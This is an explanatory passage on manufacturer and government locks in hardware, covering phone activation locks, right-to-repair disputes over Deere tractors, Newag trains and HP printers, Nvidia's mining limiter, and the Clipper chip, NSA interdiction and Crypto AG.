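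Better policing or a general fall in crime should have reduced robberies of other phones too, but nearly all of the decrease was in iPhone robberies. This is fairly good evidence that the lock deterred robbers, though it is not conclusive, because it covers one city over two years and the mix of phones people carried may have changed.

Some thieves may have switched to other brands. According to WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014), Schneiderman said robberies of Apple products had fallen by 19 per cent in New York while thefts of Samsung products had risen. He concluded that criminals were choosing phones without kill switches. Elmer-DeWitt (2014), in *No, phone thieves don't prefer Samsung to Apple*, warned against overinterpreting Schneiderman's chart. Samsung thefts can rise by a large percentage and still be less common than iPhone thefts.

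9to5Mac's *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*, which used police data from the Wall Street Journal, reported that iPhone thefts fell by only 17 per cent in Austin and 11 per cent in Oakland, and rose by 32 per cent in Seattle. Gascón suggested that thieves were still willing to risk stealing iPhones because older ones were not locked by default and locked ones could be sold for parts. That may be right, but both reasons also applied in San Francisco, so they do not explain why Seattle did so much worse.

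National estimates come from Consumer Reports' surveys. Consumer Reports (2014) estimated that thieves took 3.1 million smartphones in 2013, up from 1.6 million in 2012. Its estimate for 2014 was 2.1 million, but it cautioned that a change in its methods might explain part of the fall. Its estimate of lost phones rose from 1.4 million to 3.1 million over the same period, so the later survey may have counted as lost some phones that the earlier one would have counted as stolen. The survey for 2013 questioned 3,110 adults with home internet connections, according to Fox News, so the estimate of 3.1 million thefts probably rests on a few dozen victims.

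Officials later credited the California law itself. Hollyfield (2017) reported in July, in *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law*, that smartphone robberies had dropped by 22 per cent from 2015 to 2016 and by half since 2013. If these figures continue the series in the table, more than half of the decrease since 2013 had happened by the end of 2014, six months before the law applied to any phone. Property crime in San Francisco was also falling, by 9 per cent from 2015 to 2016 according to MacSurfer. Phone robberies fell faster, so the general trend probably explains only part of the decrease.

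None of these figures comes from a controlled study, which would be difficult because manufacturers sell the same models across the country. People in states without a law got the lock too, so there is no obvious group of states for comparison. People also replaced their phones gradually, which spread any effect over several years.

### Parts, exports and the second wave in London

A locked phone can still be sold for parts or scrap, and some thieves find ways to reinstall the software, according to Commsrisk. Locks also hinder honest businesses. If someone gives away an old phone and forgets to remove it from their account, a refurbisher cannot activate it and may have to break it up. BlackBerry planned a tool that would let authorised service centres unlock phones, which would solve this problem but also give criminals something else to steal or copy.

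Activation locks have not stopped phone theft in London. They had been standard for years when the Metropolitan Police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, described a trade worth £50 million a year, in which middlemen unlock phones or strip them for parts and gangs smuggle others abroad.

In 2025, British police and MPs pressed Apple and Google to deny their online services to phones that mobile operators had listed as stolen. The operators' list blocks a phone only on networks that use the list. Apple and Google serve phones in nearly every country, so a block on their servers would still work if a stolen phone were taken abroad.

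Apple tightened its security worldwide in 2026, after more than two years of talks with the Metropolitan Police. The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026) reported in June that iPhone theft in London had fallen by 18 per cent in a year. The police gave much of the credit to exchanging data with Apple on stolen phones, including whether the phones reconnect to a network.

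Policing may explain more of the fall than Apple's changes do. Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026) reports that theft and robbery of all phones were 19 per cent lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Unlike in San Francisco, iPhones do not appear to have fared better than other phones, though the periods compared do not match exactly.

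The decrease was also uneven within London, although a worldwide change by Apple should have affected every borough. Offences in Westminster fell by almost half, and Carey's *Apple global security change ‘protects phones from being stolen’* (2026) linked the drop in one hotspot to a two-year police effort. Police had sent drones, fast electric bikes and live facial recognition to the worst areas, and they made more than 700 arrests in September alone. CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* reported that police credited a dedicated task force.

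The "four-year low" in London was 3,963 offences in August 2026. That was the fewest for any August since 2022, but about 20 per cent more than in August 2022 itself.

As the locks improved, criminals began targeting owners. The Metropolitan Police says that thieves increasingly pose as trusted organisations to get victims' passwords, and sometimes threaten them. A drawback of letting owners turn off the lock is that criminals can trick or frighten them into doing it.

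The police still want the government to consider a law that would hold phone companies to their commitments. Blocking phones whose IMEIs are on a list of stolen devices would protect people who never turned on a lock, and a thief could not undo the block by threatening the owner. But it would also let the people who manage the list disable a phone without its owner's consent, whereas California's law left that decision to the owner. A false report could also lock out an honest buyer.

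## Manufacturer locks, remote disabling and the right to repair

A phone's owner can open its activation lock with a password, but some tractors, trains, printers and graphics cards have had locks that their owners could not open because only the manufacturer or its dealers had the necessary software. Critics of these locks campaign for a right to repair, which would give owners and any mechanic they choose access to the parts, tools and information needed for repairs. They have won laws in several US states and in the European Union.

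### Tractor parts that need approval

Parts pairing uses software to tie a component to one machine. The machine reads the component's identifier and will not work properly with that component until the manufacturer's software approves the match. Apple pairs some iPhone components this way, but the longest dispute has been about John Deere tractors.

Small computers called controllers run a modern tractor's engine, transmission and exhaust treatment. When a part fails, a typical repair goes like this:

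1. A controller detects the fault and stores a code. If the fault affects emissions, the tractor may lose power or shut down.
2. The farmer or a mechanic reads the code and fits a new part.
3. If the part is electronic, someone uses Deere's software to program it and pair it with the tractor.
4. Someone clears the fault code and, after an emissions shutdown, restarts the machine.

A farmer with a wrench and the right part can therefore still get stuck at the third step. Deere makes the only software that can perform every electronic repair on its machines. The FTC, which sued Deere with several states in January 2025, says the company gave the full version only to its authorised dealers. Farmers had to wait for a dealer's technician and pay the dealer's price, sometimes while a crop was ready to harvest.

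A controller needs the right software for its model, so some programming is unavoidable, and the dispute is about who may do it. *John Deere owners will get the right to repair their own equipment* (Raza, 2026) reports that Deere called the suit baseless and argued that it could not monopolise repairs because it did not provide them directly. Its dealers carry out the repairs, but Deere decides which software they and their competitors receive. *Deere Settles Right-to-Repair Suit With $99M Fund, Repair Commitments* (Méndez, Dey and Scarcella, 2026) reports that a judge ruled in 2025 that the company had to face the suit.

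### Trains that stopped in rival workshops

In 2021 Lower Silesian Railways, a regional operator in Poland, hired the repair company Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS) to service 11 Impuls trains after their first million kilometres. Newag, which had built the trains, had bid about $750,000 more. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) recounts that SPS followed the 20,000-page manual and reassembled the first train in spring 2022. The train's computer reported that it was ready to run, but no power reached the motors. The next train did the same. Newag blamed a "safety system" that the manual did not mention.

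SPS then hired three members of Dragon Sector, a Polish group known for winning hacking competitions. They copied the software from the on-board computers and spent months working out what it did. In various trains they found code that would stop the train if:

- it stood still for too long, at first ten days and in later versions 21;
- it spent at least ten days inside one of several areas, defined by GPS coordinates, that matched workshops able to service Newag's trains;
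- somebody replaced a certain component, which the computer detected from its serial number;
- it had travelled a million kilometres;
- the date met a certain condition.

The date condition contained a mistake. The software reported a broken compressor if the day was at least 21, the month at least 11 and the year at least 2021, testing each number separately. The programmer presumably meant any date from 21 November 2021 onward, when the train was due for servicing. The train returned from its service in January 2022, when the month was 1, so it ran normally until 21 November 2022. Woźniak adds in *Newag admits* that the train recovers every 1 December, because the day is then 1, and fails again from 21 December until the new year.

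The simpler locks also disabled trains that no competitor had worked on. iFixit's *Polish Train Maker Is Suing the Hackers Who Exposed Its Anti-Repair Tricks* reports that two trains locked up while waiting for space at SPS, which undermined Newag's claim that bad servicing was to blame. One batch of trains switched off while passing through Mińsk Mazowiecki station, leaving passengers stranded.

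Dragon Sector examined 29 trains and found undocumented functions in 24. One train also had a device that received the lock's status and was connected to a mobile modem. This suggests that somebody could check the lock remotely, but it doesn't show that anyone could trigger it that way.

Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* (2025) denies that the company ever installed anything to cause breakdowns or to keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that Newag had no motive, because maintenance was only about 5 per cent of its business and it would lose orders if its trains were unreliable. But Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector told iFixit that Newag had charged about €25,000 each time it unlocked a train.

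Newag also suggested that competitors or the hackers had tampered with the software. It then sued SPS and the hackers for copyright infringement. According to Woźniak, Newag stated in the lawsuit that neither had installed modified software, so by its own account Dragon Sector did not add the locks. Poland's national computer emergency team considered the group's findings trustworthy, and a Warsaw operator told Gizmodo that it had recorded a lock matching them. There is strong evidence that the locks existed but only circumstantial evidence that Newag ordered them, though no other company had an obvious reason to disable Newag's trains in the workshops of Newag's competitors.

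By July 2025 Newag had two lawsuits under way, in Warsaw and Gdańsk, for a total of more than $3 million. SPS was preparing a counterclaim, and Polish prosecutors and the antitrust authority had taken up the case, according to Krechetov and Savenkova. iFixit reported that three more trains had locked up the month before. Newag at first refused to unlock them, then gave in.

### Printers that rejected their ink

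In September 2016 some HP OfficeJet printers stopped accepting cartridges from other manufacturers, including cartridges that had worked the day before. HP had put the restriction into the printers' firmware months earlier, and it took effect on a set date.

Each HP cartridge has a small chip that identifies it to the printer. Through a feature HP calls dynamic security, the printer's firmware blocks cartridges whose chips do not contain HP's circuitry. Other companies learn to imitate the accepted chips, so HP changes the check through firmware updates. An owner who installs an update for security reasons may therefore be unable to use ink already in the printer.

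EFF organised a protest letter that gathered more than 10,000 signatures. Within about two weeks HP apologised for communicating badly and promised optional firmware without the restriction. In 2018 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle a class action and not to use dynamic security on the affected models again. Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million in 2020, partly for failing to tell buyers clearly about the restriction.

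HP kept dynamic security in newer printers but disclosed it more openly. A buyer who reads the notice on the box still can't use cheaper ink in the printer. Another US settlement, approved in 2025, let owners of certain models decline the updates but paid ordinary customers nothing.

HP says the restriction protects its intellectual property and print quality. In January 2024 its chief executive, Enrique Lores, told CNBC that a cartridge could carry a virus. Researchers in HP's bug bounty programme had shown that such an attack was possible, but security specialists knew of no real case. In the same interview Lores called a customer who does not buy HP's supplies a bad investment. That is a more convincing explanation, because printer makers often sell the machine cheaply and earn their money on ink.

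### The machines stolen from Melitopol

Remote disabling looked much better in Ukraine, where it was used against thieves. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in the occupied city of Melitopol and moved some of them to Chechnya, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The machines' GPS equipment showed where they had gone. When the thieves tried to start the combine harvesters, they found that somebody had locked the machines remotely.

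Many people enjoyed the story, and it is a good example of theft protection working, because the thieves had not got a working harvester. They could still sell the harvesters for parts, and CNN's source believed they were looking for someone to bypass the lock.

Cory Doctorow, a writer who had campaigned against such locks for years, warned that if someone could stop a harvester in Chechnya, Deere could stop any farmer's connected machine. An intruder who broke into Deere's systems, or a government that pressured the company, could do the same. An attack on many machines at harvest time, he said, could threaten a country's food supply.

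Both reactions are reasonable. In Melitopol the lock served the rightful owner, because the machines still belonged to the dealer. A farmer who has bought a harvester may also benefit after a theft, but has to trust the company not to disable the machine for any other reason. Giving the farmer the only key would remove most of that risk and still protect against thieves, though a farmer under occupation might have to surrender the key at gunpoint.

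### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia went further than HP by limiting which calculations its customers could run at full speed. In early 2021 gamers struggled to find graphics cards at normal prices, partly because people were buying them to mine ether, the Ethereum network's currency. Miners earned ether by repeating one kind of calculation an enormous number of times. A card's hash rate is how fast it repeats this calculation.

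In February 2021 Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, while games would run normally. Nvidia would also sell separate mining processors without display outputs. It said it wanted gaming cards to reach gamers, but it also had a financial reason. When mining becomes unprofitable, miners sell their used cards to gamers, who then buy fewer new ones from Nvidia. Gamers would have no use for a second-hand mining processor because it cannot drive a screen.

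An Nvidia spokesman said that owners could not remove the limit just by changing the driver, the software through which the operating system controls the card, because the chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another. In March Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that lifted the limit on some RTX 3060 cards. The company withdrew it, but copies were already circulating.

In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made versions of several other cards, which it labelled "Lite Hash Rate". It did not change cards it had already sold. By August, mining software was reaching about 70 per cent of full speed on the limited cards. In early 2022 criminals who had stolen Nvidia's internal data demanded that it remove the limit. By May 2022, about 15 months after the announcement, miners could run many of the cards at full speed.

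Nvidia lifted the limit only after the mining it targeted had ended. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022 for unrelated reasons, and the next month users found that a new Nvidia driver no longer enforced the limit.

The limit did not end the shortage, since cards sold well above Nvidia's recommended prices throughout 2021. Nobody knows how much worse the shortage would have been without it. Even an imperfect limit may have persuaded some miners to buy something else, but it gave the rest a strong financial reason to break it. Because they had the cards, they could try as often as they liked.

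Nvidia had some advantages that a company restricting other kinds of work might lack. Ethereum mining is a single, repetitive calculation, so it is unusually easy to recognise. Most of Nvidia's gaming customers wanted the restriction to succeed, and buyers knew about it before they paid. This probably explains why the restriction provoked much less anger than HP's printer locks did, although both companies used firmware to block something the hardware could do.

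### Safety, emissions, theft and copyright

Manufacturers usually defend repair restrictions as a safety measure. In *Nixing the Fix*, a May 2021 report to Congress, the FTC found "scant evidence" for this and other defences. Phone makers had warned that an untrained person could puncture a battery and start a fire. The FTC accepted that this could happen, but the companies had given it no evidence that independent shops were less careful than authorised ones. It also found no evidence that independent shops were more likely to misuse customers' data.

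The FTC had concentrated on phones and cars, and its findings do not automatically apply to a train that carries hundreds of people. Newag argued that railway rules require operators to check that a workshop is competent, and accused SPS of fitting unsuitable wheels and brake discs to other trains. If that is true, it is a good reason to choose another workshop, but it does not justify a secret lock. A safety system should show the driver and the mechanics why it has stopped the train, whereas this code reported a nonexistent compressor fault.

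Emissions rules give tractor makers a better argument. Some owners illegally remove exhaust equipment to save money or get more power, and full access to the software could make this easier. But the US Environmental Protection Agency told the National Farmers Union in 2023 that the Clean Air Act forbids tampering with emissions controls, not independent repair. A company can let farmers restart a tractor after fixing its exhaust system without helping them remove that system.

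Preventing theft is a good reason for some locks. Thieves can strip a locked phone for parts, so in 2024 Apple announced it would extend Activation Lock to iPhone components. A repairer who fits a part from a locked phone now has to get the previous owner's password. This deters thieves but, like the lock on whole phones, also hinders honest repairers. Preventing theft does not explain why a printer rejects a new cartridge or why a train stops working in a workshop its owner chose.

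Copyright gives manufacturers the most legal power. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to break a digital lock that protects a copyrighted work. Congress had films and music in mind, but the software in a tractor is also a copyrighted work. iFixit notes that criminal penalties reach five years in prison and a $500,000 fine, enough to frighten a small repair shop even if it is never prosecuted.

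European law is more favourable to repairers. In the Top System case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the lawful buyer of a program may decompile it (turn it back into readable code) to correct errors. In the Warsaw case, Newag argues that Dragon Sector corrected no errors and so had no need to read the software. The group had changed only stored settings, because altered software would have needed a new safety certificate before the trains could carry passengers. But as Woźniak points out, the hackers found out which settings to change by reading the software. Newag has a stronger argument about contracts, because it says the railway never bought a licence for the control software. An operator that wants to choose its own workshop would be wise to insist on such a licence.

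### Repair laws and the Deere settlement

The main legal measures cover different products and deal with locks in different ways:

| Measure | What it does about locks | What it leaves out | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US copyright exemptions | Allow people to break locks to repair tractors, cars, phones and some other devices | Selling tools that break the locks | In force until October 2027, when they need renewal |
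| Colorado's farm equipment law (2023) | Makes manufacturers supply farmers with parts, tools and software | Farmers in other states | In force since January 2024 |
| Oregon's repair law (2024) | Bans pairing that disables or degrades a part or causes misleading warnings | Farm equipment, cars, medical devices and game consoles | In force since January 2025, with state enforcement from July 2027 |
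| EU repair directive (2024) | Bans technical obstacles to repair unless the maker has a legitimate reason | Tractors, trains and printers, among others | Member states had to apply it from 31 July 2026 |
| FTC order against Deere | Makes Deere supply farmers and independent shops with dealers' repair tools | Other manufacturers | Agreed in July 2026, subject to a judge's approval |

The copyright exemptions let a farmer break the lock on a tractor, but a company that sells the farmer a tool for doing so may still be breaking the law. Most farmers cannot write the tool themselves, so the exemptions are of limited use to them. State laws try to avoid this problem by requiring manufacturers to provide what owners need for repairs.

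Oregon was the first state to restrict parts pairing, over Apple's objections, and Colorado and Washington have since passed similar restrictions. Oregon's law excludes farm equipment. The European directive's ban on obstacles to repair covers phones, washing machines and other listed household goods, but would not have applied to Newag's trains or HP's printers. The ban also exempts obstacles that have a legitimate purpose, such as protecting intellectual property, so courts will probably have to decide which obstacles it prohibits.

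Deere also signed voluntary agreements with farm organisations to provide repair tools, but 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* reports that the tools were often unavailable, expensive or worse than the dealers' versions. The agreements had little or no means of enforcement.

In April 2026 Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle a class action on behalf of more than 200,000 farmers, with "no finding of wrongdoing", according to Arnold & Porter's *John Deere’s $99 Million Settlement and the Accelerating State Right-to-Repair Landscape* (2026). After legal fees, each farmer would get an average of about $395. Willie Cade, a repair advocate, told 404 Media that this was less than one dealer visit costs. One of the farms that brought the case objected that the deal would stop farmers from challenging Deere together for a generation.

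The FTC's settlement with Deere of 8 July 2026 gives farmers much more access to repair tools but no money, and they keep the right to sue. For ten years, Deere must offer farmers and independent shops the same repair resources as its dealers, including the software for pairing new parts and restarting a tractor after an emissions shutdown. 404 Media reports that the terms tie prices to what dealers pay. Deere must also share future tools once more than half of its US dealers have them, and tell dealers not to retaliate against customers who do their own repairs.

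Parts pairing remains, so a new controller will still need Deere's software before it works. A farmer whose tractor breaks down at harvest may not care if the tool is affordable and works, but will still depend on Deere to supply it. The order expires after ten years unless Deere violates it and a court extends it.

The settlement also leaves open whether Deere broke the law. The law firm Paul Weiss saw it as showing a preference for quick, practical relief over long litigation. Lipton (2026) reported in *Deere Settlement Is a Win for the Right to Repair* that advocates welcomed the result but that it raised questions about why the government had not gone to trial. A victory in court could have given farmers a precedent to use against other manufacturers, though a defeat would have left them with only the weaker class action deal. The order has legal force only once Judge Iain Johnston signs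 it, and in late July the FTC still listed the case as pending.

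## Government access to hardware, from the Clipper chip to supply-chain implants

Governments have also wanted access to other people's hardware, mostly to eavesdrop on them. The US government tried this openly in 1993 with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys it would hold, but hardly anyone bought it. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, later showed that the agency was secretly altering network equipment on its way to buyers. Governments now regularly accuse each other's manufacturers of hiding something in their products, on evidence that ranges from conclusive to almost none.

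### How investigators would have decrypted a call

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted its calls. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recounts that the government worried criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly planned a replacement for the device's encryption, and AT&T agreed to use it. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the devices, 9,000 in an early plan, at about $1,000 each. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) announced the scheme on 16 April as a voluntary programme to make telephone calls more private while allowing lawful wiretaps.

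The Clipper chip encrypted each call with a new 80-bit session key, using an algorithm that the NSA had designed and kept secret. Each chip also had its own permanent key, the unit key. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that, under an arrangement called key escrow, the government would split a copy of every unit key into two pieces and store one at the Commerce Department and the other at the Treasury.

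To rebuild a unit key, investigators would compare the two pieces bit by bit and write 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. If Commerce held 1010 and the Treasury held 0110, the key would be 1100. If the pieces were random, neither department could learn anything about the key from its own piece, because every key would still be possible, depending on the other piece.

At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit packet called the Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF:

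| Part of the LEAF | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number | 32 bits | Identifies the chip |
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Lets investigators decrypt the call |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip check the LEAF |

The chip then encrypted the whole packet with a "family key", which was the same in every Clipper chip and known to investigators. A wiretap would work like this:

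1. Investigators with a court order record the encrypted call and its LEAF.
2. They decrypt the LEAF with the family key and read the serial number.
3. They send the serial number and proof of the court order to the two departments, which each return a piece of the unit key.
4. They combine the pieces and use the unit key to decrypt the session key.
5. They use the session key to decrypt the call.

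A single unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of a conversation. It would also decrypt every other recorded call made or received with that chip. The owner could not change the key, so after a wiretap ended, only the government's procedures would protect later calls.

### The 16-bit checksum

The NSA gave Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, a prototype card for encrypting email and files, and agreed that he could publish what he found. The card contained a more advanced version of the chip. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) examined how the chip made sure people sent a LEAF that investigators could use.

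The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had accepted a LEAF. But it did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check whether the LEAF contained the right session key. It could only test the checksum, which had 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit number had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing.

A sender could generate random numbers and test them on their own chip until one passed, then send it as the LEAF. The recipient's chip would accept it and the conversation would proceed normally, but investigators who decrypted the false LEAF would find a meaningless serial number and no usable key. Each test took Blaze's card 38 milliseconds, so the search would take about 42 minutes on average, or less than 45 seconds with 60 cards. If both people wanted to avoid wiretaps, they could skip the search. Each could have their own chip generate a LEAF and feed it back to that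 chip, without sending one to the other person.

The attack removed the government's access to the user's messages, which if anything made them safer, and it did not help anyone eavesdrop. Blaze acknowledged that 42 minutes was far too long a delay for a telephone call, though it might be acceptable for email or stored files, and that the finished cards might behave differently. NIST (1994) answered that the technology still met its basic objective and was the only one available that offered strong security while allowing lawful wiretaps.

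A longer checksum would have made the search impractical, but the LEAF had no spare bits, so the designers would have had to shorten another part or enlarge the packet, and enlarging it would have meant changing many of the chips and products that used it. Blaze understood that the NSA planned to discourage such attacks in future devices. His finding was still embarrassing, because the government had kept its algorithm secret partly to stop people from using it without the LEAF, and a fairly simple program now let them do so.

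### Why the Clipper chip failed

Opposition had started long before Blaze's paper. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that only two of the 320 public comments NIST received on the proposal were favourable. A trade association of 26 large computer companies criticised the plan's economics. Its members included AT&T, which was building the only telephone device that used the chip. In January 1994 more than three dozen cryptographers and privacy specialists signed a letter, organised by Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (1994), asking President Clinton to abandon the scheme. The organisation also collected more than 47,000 signatures over the internet for a petition, *Computer Users Call on Administration to Drop Encoding Plan*, which it described as the largest electronic petition up to then.

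A Time/CNN poll found that 80 per cent of Americans opposed the chip. Many of them had probably never heard of it until the pollster described it, so the poll is weaker evidence of public anger than the petition.

Critics did not trust the government to hold the keys or the NSA to supply a secret algorithm. Outside experts with security clearances had examined the algorithm and found no shortcut for breaking it, but the panel had limited time and resources. Other critics feared that the government would eventually ban encryption it could not read. In February 1994 the White House approved the Clipper chip as a federal standard anyway, while repeating that its use was voluntary. Buyers could choose another product, but anyone who wanted the chip's encryption had to accept government access.

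Few buyers chose the Clipper chip. According to the National Research Council, AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 of its telephone security devices by early 1996, including versions without the chip. Most buyers of the Clipper-only model were government customers. Blaze's *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device* reports that most of the units the government bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

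Accounts differ on why Clipper failed. Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's paper the "final death blow". Blaze thinks the scheme would have failed even with a better checksum, because a database of everyone's keys would have attracted spies and because software was making encryption almost free just as the government asked people to buy a special chip. The academic paper *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that industry's warning about lost sales abroad was decisive. Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* explains that foreign customers would avoid American products that were ready for wiretapping if they could buy comparable local ones that were not.

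Cost and distrust seem to explain the device's poor sales better than the export argument does, since Americans did not want it either. The export argument better explains why the government gave up the wider policy. For several years after 1994, the government promoted software versions of key escrow and offered to let companies export stronger encryption if they kept copies of the keys. In September 1999 it removed nearly all restrictions on exporting consumer encryption products, without requiring companies to keep keys. The Clipper chip therefore counts as withdrawn, although the government took about six years to abandon key escrow.

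The police had warned that encryption would block their access to criminals' conversations. Blaze notes that investigators encountered encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the federal report for 2010, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures predate the widespread use of encrypted messaging apps, but his explanation is still relevant. A message has to be readable on the sender's and receiver's machines, so a determined government can target those machines.

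### How the NSA altered equipment in transit

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal NSA newsletter, describes how agency staff intercepted servers, routers and other network equipment being shipped to the people or organisations they were spying on. They took the equipment to a secret location and installed beacon implants, which are hidden components or programs that contact the agency once the device is running. They then repackaged the equipment and sent it on to the buyer.

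The agency called this interdiction. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014) quotes another NSA document that defines it as modifying equipment "in a target's supply chain".

The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter article in a book in May 2014. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) shows the article's photograph of a team working on a router from Cisco, the largest American maker of network equipment. *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier, 2015) quotes from a more complete version. Several months after one delivery to Syria's state telecommunications company, a beacon called back and let the agency explore the company's network.

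The article describes interdiction as one of the most productive operations of the unit that carried it out, but the published documents do not show how many shipments the unit opened. Each interception took skilled people and careful resealing of the box, so this was a way to spy on selected targets rather than on everyone who bought a router. Foreign buyers still had reason to worry, because they could not tell whether they had been selected. Choosing an honest manufacturer did not protect them, since the NSA needed only to know when and where a shipment was going.

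### The implant catalogue and the makers' role

People often confuse these documents with a catalogue of spying tools that appeared five months earlier. Der Spiegel's *NSA's Secret Toolbox*, published at the end of December 2013, describes the catalogue, which runs to nearly 50 pages and lists products from an NSA technical unit. A rigged monitor cable that let agents see the screen cost $30, and a pack of 50 USB plugs with hidden radios cost more than $1 million. The magazine did not say who had leaked the catalogue, and some specialists doubt that it was Snowden.

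The catalogue lists implants for equipment made by Cisco, Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Juniper and Huawei. Some were hidden in the BIOS and others in hard drive firmware. Agents could install many of them over the internet, and had to intercept equipment in transit only for the rest. Much of the catalogue dates from 2008.

The catalogue is good evidence of what the NSA could do to particular products, but it doesn't show whose machines the agency had altered. The newsletter article is good evidence that the NSA altered real shipments, though it gives few technical details. Cisco had nothing to repair because, as its *Customer Recommendations* points out, the article identified no specific Cisco product, described no implant technique and disclosed no new vulnerability.

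Neither document shows that manufacturers helped. Der Spiegel found no sign that the companies in the catalogue had supported the NSA or even known about the tools. Cisco said it did not work with any government to modify its equipment, and Hewlett-Packard said it did not believe the report.

Other reports offer some evidence that companies cooperated with the government. In September 2013 the New York Times reported, citing one unnamed person, that an American manufacturer had agreed to put a backdoor into hardware that a foreign target had ordered. That December, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made an NSA-designed random number generator the default in one of its products. Cryptographers already suspected that the NSA could predict the generator's output. RSA denied knowingly weakening its product. These reports make it hard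 to believe that the whole industry was innocent, but they do not show that Cisco or any other manufacturer took part in interdiction.

### The cost to American companies

John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, wrote to President Obama in May 2014 to complain about interdiction. He said the company could not operate in this way and asked for new standards of conduct for government surveillance. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* also reports that Cisco's general counsel protested publicly. The following year, Cisco said it would ship equipment for its most sensitive customers to addresses that had no obvious connection with them, which makes a particular buyer's router harder to find.

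In November 2013 Cisco reported that its orders in China had already fallen by 18 per cent from the year before, and its executives said that Snowden's disclosures were making Chinese customers hesitate. But orders also fell by 18 per cent in India, 25 per cent in Brazil and 30 per cent in Russia, and demand in emerging markets was generally weak. News of the interdiction cannot have caused the fall in China, which came six months before the photograph of the Cisco box appeared.

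Chinese procurement lists changed more sharply. In February 2015 Reuters found that the list of products approved for central government purchases included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. The number of foreign brands fell by a third. Over the same two years the list grew by more than 2,000 products, nearly all of them Chinese. The government had wanted to support domestic companies before Snowden's disclosures, so his documents may have been as much an excuse as a reason for the change. The list also did not cover everything that Chinese companies or state-owned enterprises bought.

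The largest estimates of lost business were forecasts for cloud computing. In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, estimated that US cloud companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years, assuming that 10 or 20 per cent of their foreign business went to competitors. It had little evidence beyond a survey in which 10 per cent of respondents outside the US said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. The research company Forrester suggested that losses could reach $180 billion, but in 2015 it cut its estimate to about $47 billion.

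Amazon's cloud revenue roughly quadrupled between 2013 and 2016, from about $3 billion to $12 billion. It might have grown faster without the disclosures, but any lost sales can't be measured. The forecasts are best read as evidence that the industry was worried.

### Crypto AG and Huawei

For years the US government had warned other countries that Chinese network equipment might contain backdoors. In *How the NSA Tampers with US-Made Internet Routers*, Greenwald (2014) argued that the US government was doing what it accused China of doing. The NSA was also spying on Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of such equipment. According to a slide quoted by The Washington Times (2021), the agency wanted to know how to exploit Huawei's products because many of its targets used them. It also worried that they would help China eavesdrop or disrupt networks.

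In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported in February 2020. The company sold machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. The two agencies arranged for it to sell many customers machines whose encryption the agencies could break. The German service gave up its ownership in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

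The reporters had seen the agencies' internal histories, and a Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed that Swiss intelligence had known about the arrangement since 1993. This is the best-proven case of a hidden government backdoor in commercial hardware. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, probably because they suspected the company's Western connections. They protected themselves by acting without proof, and other governments have likewise decided not to wait for proof before acting on their suspicions about Huawei.

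Australia effectively barred Huawei from its 5G mobile networks in 2018, the US restricted the company's business in 2019, and in 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. None of the three governments published proof of a deliberate backdoor. Australia was concerned that a supplier might have to obey a foreign government, and China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. US officials told the Wall Street Journal in 2020 that Huawei could secretly enter networks through the connections meant for police wiretaps, but did not release the evidence. Huawei denied the claim and said it would refuse any order to spy.

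There is a case for excluding a supplier even when no one has found a backdoor in its equipment. A network operator depends on its supplier for updates for many years, and any update could make harmless equipment harmful. Intel's control of the Management Engine's signing keys raises the same problem. The argument's weakness is that it applies to almost any foreign supplier, including American ones, and a company can do very little to disprove it.

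### Supermicro and Intel

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American company with suppliers in China. It said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and cited 17 unnamed sources. Supermicro's shares lost about 40 per cent of their value in a day.

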